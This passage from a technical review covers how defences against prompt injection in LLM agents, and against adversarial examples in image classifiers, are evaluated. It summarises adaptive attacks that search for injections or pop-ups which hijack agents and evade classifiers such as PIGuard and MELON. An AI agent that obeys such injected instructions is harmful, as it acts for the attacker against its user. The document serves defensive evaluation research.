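*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured all four rates for several agents and ten defences. Its adaptive attacker can write to something the agent reads but has no access to the weights and doesn't know which defence is in use. For each attacker goal, a separate language model works for six rounds. In each round it writes a new injection, receives the number of user tasks that injection hijacked, and tries to write a better one. The static attack is one of AgentDojo's fixed injections. The tests cover 389 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo's bank, chat service and travel agency.

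PIGuard, one of the ten defences, is a classifier that scores each sentence of a tool's output. Before the agent read the output, Ma and colleagues removed any sentence that PIGuard flagged. The table shows the attack success rates for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | Undefended | With PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 52.4% | 28.0% |

PIGuard appears to prevent every hijack under the static attack. Under the adaptive attack it prevents a little under half of them, which is still a substantial benefit. No pairing of these numbers shows a higher attack success rate on the defended agent than on the undefended one, because even the static attack often succeeded on the undefended agent. Some of PIGuard's benefit may come from making the agent less capable, since it cut the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 66.7% to 43.9%.

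The result was different for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a more capable model. The adaptive attack succeeded in 8.2% of cases with PIGuard, which Ma and colleagues report was more than the static attack achieved without it. Because the model already resisted the static attack well, the comparison mainly shows that the static attack was a poor measure of the undefended agent's vulnerability. It is not good evidence that PIGuard weakened the agent.

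Claude-Haiku-4.5 resisted the static attack even better. Converted into numbers of hijacks out of 389, its results with PIGuard were as follows.

| Attack | Undefended | With PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 1 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 7 | 3 |

The adaptive attack hijacked the agent defended by PIGuard three times, while the static attack hijacked the undefended agent once. When both agents faced the same attack, whether static or adaptive, PIGuard reduced the number of hijacks. The counts are too small to show that PIGuard helped, but they illustrate how a defence can look harmful when the defended agent faces a stronger attack. On this model, nine of the ten defences look harmful if the undefended agent faces only the static attack, but none does if both agents face the adaptive one.

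### Why an adaptive attack can do worse than a static one

On the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static one (52.4% compared with 58.6%). The gap was much larger on Gemini-2.5-Flash (34.7% compared with 50.4%). The best possible adaptive attacker would do at least as well as the static attack, because it could use the static injection whenever it found nothing better.

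Ma and colleagues' search starts from existing injections, including the static one, but must return a new injection that differs from all of them. They made this rule to measure what the search adds to known attacks. They acknowledge that a real attacker could use the best of the starting injections, so for each goal the attacker's success rate is at least the higher of the static and adaptive results.

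The search also tends to produce less direct injections, which get past filters more easily but are worse at making an agent obey. Ma and colleagues saw this trade-off when they gave the search more information about PIGuard, including the classifier's scores and the reason each attempt failed. The success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% because the new injections avoided the filter but were less effective at persuading the agent. More rounds raised the success rate slightly, from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve.

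*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Progent. Progent checks every tool call against a set of rules instead of trying to recognise injections. A language model writes the rules for the user's task and can loosen them as the agent works. The adaptive attack was a single hand-written template meant to make that model permit the attacker's action, with no search for better versions. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the table gives average success rates over three runs.

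| AgentDojo environment | Undefended, static | Progent, static | Progent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Chat service | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Over the three runs, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often than the static one in the bank (8 out of 216, compared with 4) and less often in the chat service (5 out of 120, compared with 13), though these counts are very small. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the request look harmless to the rule-writing model also made it less forceful to the agent.

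The 2.6% average is therefore weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers, as Narisetty and colleagues themselves say. They work for a company that builds security tools on this kind of defence, and their study has not been peer-reviewed. They also did not try the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, so one of the four measurements is missing here too. The omission matters less in this case, because even the static attack succeeded far more often against the undefended agent than any attack they tried against Progent.

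An adaptive search can also fail completely. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way of training agents to resist injections, reports an attempt to optimise attacks with reinforcement learning. For most combinations of model and defence, no attempt earned a reward, so the search had nothing to improve on. The paper rightly says that a failed search is not evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. If the search failed this way on an undefended agent but worked on a defended one, the defended agent would show a higher attack success rate only because of the search.

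### Comparing the best attack on each agent

Each attack's success rate is a lower bound on an agent's true vulnerability $V$, so the highest rate is the best bound available. If $K$ is the set of attacks tried on an agent $M$, then apart from chance and counting errors,

$$B(M) = \max_{k \in K} m_k(M) \le V(M)$$

The comparison should be between $B(D)$ and $B(U)$, with static and adaptive attacks tried on both agents, because the best attack may differ between them. For GPT-4o-mini, the best attack is the static one without PIGuard (58.6%) and the adaptive one with it (28.0%), so the defence reduces the highest success rate found by 30.6 points. The measured reduction would be 58.6 points using only the static attack and 24.4 points using only the adaptive one.

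Choosing the best attack separately for each environment or attacker goal gives a tighter bound than choosing one attack for the whole test. In the Progent study, the adaptive attack succeeded more often in the bank environment, while the static attack did so in the chat service. Taking the higher rate in each environment gives an average success rate of 4.8%, compared with 4.2% and 2.6% for the two attacks separately.

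The rule is fair only if the evaluator attacks both agents with equal effort. An evaluator who runs ten rounds of search against the defended agent should run ten against the undefended one, and should try every injection found on one agent against the other. The highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the attack's true success rate, and more so when there are more results to choose from. Running the chosen attack again and reporting only the new result removes this bias.

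The two success rates being compared must also be measured on the same cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports each defence's highest static and highest adaptive success rates, but measures the static rate on 420 cases and the adaptive rate on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Several defences with low static rates had adaptive rates of up to 50%, or 20 of the 40 cases. If the attack failed on all the other cases, the adaptive rate over all 420 would be less than 5%.

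In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups to try to make two web agents sign in, grant a permission or download a file for the attacker. One agent saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Without a defence, a fixed set of pop-ups succeeded in 92.0% of runs on the first agent and 89.3% on the second. When the agents were defended, a language model adapted the pop-ups to each defence over up to ten rounds, and these succeeded in an average of 91.9% of runs on the first agent and 92.0% on the second.

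The second agent thus appears slightly easier to attack with a defence, but Zhang and colleagues did not report adaptive attacks on the undefended agents. As with the perplexity filter, results against the detectors give a minimum success rate for such attacks, because the detectors could only stop a run and did not otherwise change the agent. Adapted pop-ups got past one detector and succeeded in 96.9% of runs on the screenshot agent and 95.9% on the other. The undefended agents must therefore be at least about that vulnerable, and so more vulnerable than the defended agents were on average.

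Three warnings added to the screenshot agent's prompt also appeared to do harm, raising the fixed pop-ups' success from 92.0% to between 96.5% and 98.7%. The harm is smaller when the attack is adapted. Adapted pop-ups succeeded between 98.7% and 99.3% of the time against these warnings, at most 2.4 points above the same 96.9% minimum for the undefended agent. The warnings may have helped the fixed pop-ups, but an attacker who adapts would have gained very little from them.

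### Two increases that remain

The rule does not remove every anomaly in Ma and colleagues' results. When they used ProtectAI, another classifier, to delete suspicious sentences, the static attack's successes on Claude-Haiku-4.5 rose from 1 to 11 out of 389. The adaptive attack succeeded 7 times without a defence, so the best attack had 11 successes with the defence and 7 without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the rise from 1 to 11 under the same attack is harder to dismiss as chance. Ten of the 11 successes were in the chat service, where a few tasks or goals may account for them.

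Zhan and colleagues used the same classifier to reject a tool's whole output, which could not make an agent easier to hijack. Deleting single sentences leaves the agent with a text that the attacker did not write, and the deletions might make an injection look less suspicious. This might also explain the keyword filter's result in the banking tests. Reading the eleven filtered texts would show whether it happened here.

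The other increase occurred on Gemini-2.5-Flash when delimiters were placed around untrusted text. The best attack's success rate rose from 50.4% to 54.5% on the 389 AgentDojo cases, and from 52.0% to 57.0% on 560 cases from a second benchmark. Neither rise is statistically significant alone. But Lee and colleagues also found that delimiters helped their strongest attack on this model, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for all three results.

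### What a success rate above 90% proves

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effort to break defences for language models. The team attacked twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

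The researchers used four methods: gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Depending on the defence, the attacker had full access to the model, saw its output probabilities, or saw only its answers. The researchers assumed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

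| Defence against prompt injection | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and the sandwich | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (fine-tuning) | 2% | 96% |
| MELON, attacker unaware of the defence | | 76% |
| MELON, attacker aware of the defence | | 95% |
| PIGuard | | 71% |

The MELON defence runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Telling the attacker how MELON works raised the attack success rate by 19 percentage points. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, at least one human participant succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

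"Adaptive" therefore covers attacks of very different strength. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), one existing attack broke only 2 of 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had also used, and another broke 6 with a budget of 25 queries. Success rates from different studies are also unsafe to compare. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against PIGuard, higher than the 58.6% that Ma and colleagues measured on their undefended GPT-4o-mini agent. But Nasr and colleagues gave their search the classifier's confidence scores and a much larger budget, and the two experiments were unrelated, so the higher figure doesn't show that the defence made attacks more likely to succeed.

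A 96% attack success rate against MetaSecAlign disproves any claim that only 2% of attacks can succeed. It doesn't prove that MetaSecAlign made the model weaker, because a low static success rate doesn't show that the undefended model was less vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues don't claim that the defences did harm. They also warn against comparing their results between defences, because they followed each defence's original test and chose the attack they expected to work best.

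Their results on undefended models suggest that the defences were mostly ineffective rather than harmful. For the prompt-level defences, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it. Against Data Sentinel, which tests each input for injections before the model uses it, they made the model perform the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would. For detectors that block a whole input, adaptive attacks succeeded at a high rate, and the rate for the undefended model must be at least that high, as it was with the perplexity filter.

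## How to test whether the anomaly is real

An author or reviewer who finds the anomaly can look for its cause in five steps: recount the successes, repeat the runs, strengthen the attack on the undefended model, remove the defence piece by piece, and try different kinds of attack. The easier steps come first because the later ones depend on them. For example, strengthening the attack doesn't help if the two success rates have different denominators.

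### Recount on the same inputs

For classifiers, the recount should use only the images that the defended and undefended models both label correctly without an attack. For agents, it should use the same pairs of user task and attacker goal for both models, scored the same way. Both recounts require the result for each input. If the anomaly disappears, it came from how successes were counted and is not evidence that the defence does harm.

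The recount is also a chance to check which label the attack uses. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe an evaluation whose attack pushed the model away from its predicted label instead of the true one. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. This bug inflates measured robustness more for the less accurate model, which is usually the defended one. It would therefore normally hide an anomaly, but it could create one if the undefended model were less accurate.

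### Repeat the runs and count the inputs that changed

In an invented example, an attack runs on 200 images that both models label correctly beforehand.

| | Fooled the undefended model | Did not fool it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled the defended model | 70 | 24 | 94 |
| Did not fool it | 10 | 96 | 106 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The success rate is 47% with the defence and 40% without it. McNemar's test, used earlier for the agent defences, counts only the 34 images whose outcome differed. If the defence made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a tossed coin. With $b = 24$ images fooled only with the defence and $c = 10$ only without it,

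$$z = \frac{24-10}{\sqrt{24+10}} \approx 2.4$$

which passes the usual threshold of 1.96. An exact calculation gives a 2.4% chance of a split at least this uneven. A test that treated the two sets of results as independent would give a $z$ of only 1.4 and miss the difference.

The same two success rates can also come from much weaker evidence. If 64 images had changed in one direction and 50 in the other, the rates would still be 47% and 40%, but $z$ would be 1.3. Authors who report an anomaly should therefore publish both counts, $b$ and $c$.

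The coin-toss reasoning depends on images varying independently. If a whole run can go well or badly, as in Carlini's sixteen runs of FGSM on DEEPSEC, the test overstates the strength of the evidence. The remedy is to run the attack several times on each model and check that the gap between the models is larger than the spread across runs on each one. When the defence is a training method, the repeats should include retraining, because comparing one pair of networks can't show whether the defence is harmful or the training run was unlucky.

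Defences that make random choices need another control. In a study of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues found one that mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, depending on its random draws. If every image had a 5% chance of this, an attacker who submitted the same unaltered image 20 times would get at least one wrong label 64% of the time. An attack that makes many attempts and stops at the first success would therefore look effective even if its changes did nothing. To check for this, the evaluator can submit the unaltered image as many times as the attack queries the model. If the anomaly also appears with unaltered images, the defence has a real weakness against anyone who can retry, but the adversarial changes are not the cause.

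A difference in attack success rate between the defended and undefended models needs explaining only if it is larger than the variation between runs. If it is, this attack does succeed more often on the defended model, but a better attack might not.

### Strengthen the attack on the undefended model

The easiest improvement is to try, on the undefended model, every adversarial example that fooled the defended one. In the invented table, 24 images fooled only the defended model. If the altered versions of 15 of them also fool the undefended model, then the original attack on that model missed them. Counting them raises its total from 80 to 95, which removes the anomaly.

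The next improvement is to run a more thorough attack. In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a budget of 8/255 generally need no more than 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. They also recommend trying several step sizes and at least ten random starting points, and running attacks that target each wrong class in turn as well as attacks that only move away from the right one.

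Refining an attack can greatly lower a defence's measured accuracy. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested combined several networks through an error-correcting code, and its inventors reported 57% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues removed a numerically unstable calculation and changed the loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then reduced it to below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and counting the attack as successful if any step of the search fooled the model.

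Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran 100 steps of PGD on an undefended image classifier with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and its accuracy fell to 0%, the lowest any defended model could score. If an ordinary undefended CIFAR-10 network still labels many images correctly at this budget, the attack was probably weak. In the experiments by Gomes, replacing FGSM with PGD was enough to reverse the anomaly. There is no comparable reference point for agents, because even a good attack may fail on many undefended agents.

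The evaluator should put the same extra effort into attacking both models. If the success rate on the undefended model rises to match the rate on the defended one, the anomaly came from a weak baseline attack. If both rates stop rising and the gap remains, the defence may have made the model more vulnerable, or the attack on the undefended model may have a problem that extra effort doesn't fix.

### Plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it

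Zimmermann and colleagues developed a test for stuck attacks. It modifies a network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds one.

One test plants an adversarial example for each test image. It keeps every layer of the network except the last, which it replaces with a new layer that chooses between two answers. This layer is trained to give one answer for the original image and 999 random variations inside the perturbation budget, and the other answer for a single variation at the edge of the budget, which is the planted adversarial example. If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, the image is skipped. The layer is also rescaled so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's, since some attacks fail on unusually large or small logits.

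Zimmermann and colleagues then run the original attack on the modified network. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds any adversarial example, and the pass mark is 0.95. Random search serves as a control, because if it does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy. Even a good attack fails if the test is too hard, so they recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random search still does much worse.

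They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Some of these defences were also among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The worst attack, on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. Its code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate to 100%. The defence's accuracy under attack, originally reported as 60.15%, fell to 1% or less.

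Defences with a detector need a second version of the test, because an attack that ignores the detector may pass the ordinary version if the detector rarely reacts to the modified network. The second version plants an example that the detector flags, which the attack must find. The original attack on one such defence scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

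Zimmermann and colleagues designed the test for defended models, but it also applies to undefended ones, so an evaluator investigating an anomaly should run it on both. If the attack passes on the defended model but fails on the undefended one, a weak baseline attack probably caused the anomaly.

Passing the test is less informative than failing it. Two of the thirteen evaluations passed despite being flawed. One was the evaluation with the wrong label, an error the test cannot detect because the modified network always starts with the right answer. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. But failing doesn't prove that an attack is useless, since four of the improved attacks failed even though they had broken their defences.

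### Six signs of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues monitor the attack while it runs. They define six signs that a gradient attack has failed for reasons other than the model's robustness.

| Sign | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or calculating it causes an error | Use a smooth substitute (BPDA) or the logits |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over many nearby points |
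| Discarded success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a later point that was not one | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | In the last ten steps, the loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range | Take more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The example fools the surrogate but not the target | Attack the whole defence |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even when it may change the image without limit | Change the loss |

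The evaluator checks the first two signs on a few images before running the full attack, since either would make the run pointless. The evaluator checks the next three after the run, and the last only if the attack is still failing. Pintor and colleagues found the discarded-success bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, so a baseline attack run with default settings may well have had it.

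None of the signs appeared in two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network that kept 48% accuracy. The original evaluation of each of the seven other defences showed at least one sign. Those evaluations had reported accuracies between 32% and 95%, but after the fixes none of the seven defences kept more than 9%. The highest, k-WTA, still showed two signs, which suggests that a better attack would reduce its accuracy further. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced a k-WTA network's accuracy to 0%.

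Each of these evaluations used only 100 images, which is enough to show that a defence fails but not to compare two models that differ by a few points. Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer defences on ten images each. Attacks without a budget failed on at least two of the ten images for every defence, and on all ten for at least one. These failures make the reported accuracies doubtful, but Pintor and colleagues did not go on to break the defences.

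The signs are as useful on an undefended model as on a defended one. The very confident undefended networks described earlier would show the first sign immediately, because their gradients round to zero.

### Remove the defence piece by piece

A defence usually brings other changes with it. Its inventors may have used a smaller network or a different training schedule to offset its side effects. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing only the parts meant to provide robustness, then attacking the resulting undefended model. If the attack still fails, one of the remaining parts is probably interfering with it.

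The same control can help show which part of the defence makes the model easier to attack. If the stripped model is already easier to attack than the original undefended one, the accompanying changes are at least partly responsible. If it isn't, the evaluator can restore the components one at a time and see which one raises the attack's success rate. When a component affects training, the evaluator has to retrain the model without it, because switching it off afterwards would leave weights it had already shaped.

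Many defences can also be adjusted in strength. At a very weak setting, the model should be as easy to attack as the undefended one, and if it isn't, the attack is faulty. If the defence really makes the model easier to attack, the success rate should rise as the setting gets stronger, as it did with the noise in private training. For a randomised defence, the evaluator can fix the random choices, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness.

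The k-WTA defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the loss has many small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The inventors reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that combined k-WTA with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

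With adversarial training alone, a model still classifies roughly half of the images correctly at this budget, so adding k-WTA removed nearly all of the benefit. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jumps might create adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be correct and confident. They did not test that idea separately from the other explanation, that k-WTA weakened the attack used in training.

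Carlini and colleagues advise testing any new attack written for these comparisons on models known, or deliberately built, to be weak before using it on others. An attack that fails on those models might fail on every model. For an agent, the evaluator could build a version that obeys one known kind of injected instruction and check that the search finds that kind.

### Try attacks of a different kind

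Attacks that work in nearly the same way can all fail for the same reason. The inventors of ADP, the ensemble that appeared to do harm in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested it with PGD and two close relatives, all limited to ten steps. When Pintor and colleagues increased the steps to 100, ADP's accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with attacks that use no gradients, attacks that see only the predicted label, transfer attacks, and at least 10,000 random changes to each image. These should rarely succeed on an image where the best white-box attack fails. The evaluator should compare the attacks image by image, because averages can hide such cases. If random noise or a black-box attack finds many adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed on the undefended model, the attack success rate measured for that model was too low.

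Some defences should be tested by measuring how much an attack must change the input, instead of how often it succeeds. One of the thirteen defences uses a Fourier transform to resist attacks that change a few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues fooled it by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 reported earlier for an undefended model. Needing fewer pixels for the defended model is technically an anomaly, but they treat the difference as within the margin of error, so the defence had no measurable effect.

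If several kinds of attack, each carefully tuned for both models, all succeed more often on the defended model, the best explanation is that the defence made the model more vulnerable. If only some do, the evaluator should count an input as vulnerable when any of the attacks breaks it, then compare the totals for the two models.

### Thirteen defences that had claimed adaptive evaluation

Researchers who call their attacks adaptive may still have skipped most of these steps. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known techniques to break all thirteen defences, which came from three leading machine-learning conferences. The inventors of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the inventors of the other didn't reply.

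The original attacks often had too few steps, left out part of the defence, or reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Some maximised a loss that did not measure success properly, so even a perfect search could have failed. In one case, a detector looked for images whose logits changed unusually under random noise, and its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks were easy to detect because they made the network either unusually confident or barely wrong. Tramèr and colleagues instead made images whose logits imitated those of an ordinary image from another class. Their final attack always fooled the classifier without triggering the detector.

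"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" reports attacks that broke all thirteen defences it examined. The researchers chose those defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many published defences would fail. When a paper calls its attack adaptive, a reader still needs to know what the researchers changed, how long they ran the attack, and whether they tried as hard to break the undefended model.

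### How much of this can be automated

Recounting, repeated runs and checks for most of the six signs are easy to automate. Designing an attack for an unfamiliar defence is harder, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it could not be automated. Ready-made attacks can give very different results on the same model. When Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of an automatic PGD attack on one detector-based defence, one left the model with 3% accuracy and the other with 68%.

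Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language-model agents could produce images that fooled a defence, given its paper and code. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 rewritten as clear exercises for students. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises.

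The gap suggests that much of the difficulty lay in messy research code, since the exercises use real defence ideas from the literature. The figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what later agents can do. An automatic break does not settle whether a defence works, because the benchmark may contain a simplified or poorly tuned version of it. Many defences are also hard to run at all. The researchers selected 211 papers with public code but could reproduce only 46, mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions.

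Newer work on prompt injection supports the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues' automated search found weaknesses that a fixed attack had missed, but it sometimes did worse than that attack. Nasr and colleagues' search did worse than human participants. Automated checks can therefore expose a weak evaluation, but when they find no problem, that is much weaker evidence that the evaluation is sound.

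### How far the anomaly should change belief in other results

A reader who finds the anomaly in a paper usually cannot run these tests, but still has to decide how far to trust the paper's other numbers. To illustrate how with invented figures, suppose that 300 of 1,000 papers on defences have a serious evaluation flaw, such as faulty attack code, that also affects their other results. The anomaly appears in 25% of the flawed evaluations and 5% of the sound ones, where it reflects real harm or chance. Authors explain the anomaly with proper tests 80% of the time when their evaluation is sound and 20% of the time when it is flawed.

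| Papers | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| No anomaly | 225 | 665 | 25% |
| Anomaly, explained | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Anomaly, unexplained | 60 | 7 | 90% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. For an unexplained anomaly, the odds that the evaluation is flawed are

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.25}{0.05} \times \frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 8.6$$

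The second factor comes from the anomaly and the third from the missing explanation. Suppose that any other number in a paper has a 90% chance of being about right if the evaluation is sound and a 30% chance if it is flawed. Before looking for an anomaly, a reader should give such a number a 72% chance of being about right. An unexplained anomaly lowers this to 36%, while an explained one lowers it only to 69%.

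The missing explanation matters because careful authors are more likely to notice a strange result and find its cause. Only an explanation backed by tests is evidence of that care, since authors with flawed evaluations can offer an untested guess as easily as anyone else. A guess should therefore change the odds that a paper is flawed very little, leaving them at about 68%, the share of flawed papers among all those with an anomaly.

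The percentages depend on the invented inputs. If only 10% of evaluations were flawed, an unexplained anomaly would raise the probability of a flaw to 69% instead of 90%. The size of the update depends mainly on how much more often unexplained anomalies occur in flawed evaluations than in sound ones, and nobody has measured that ratio.

Finding no anomaly is only slightly reassuring. In the invented example, it lowers the probability of a flaw from 30% to 25%, and 225 of the 300 flawed evaluations show no anomaly. Some faults prevent an anomaly from appearing, such as gradient masking in the defended model or replaying only the images that fooled the undefended one. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still defeat a model when none of their six signs is present, and Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.
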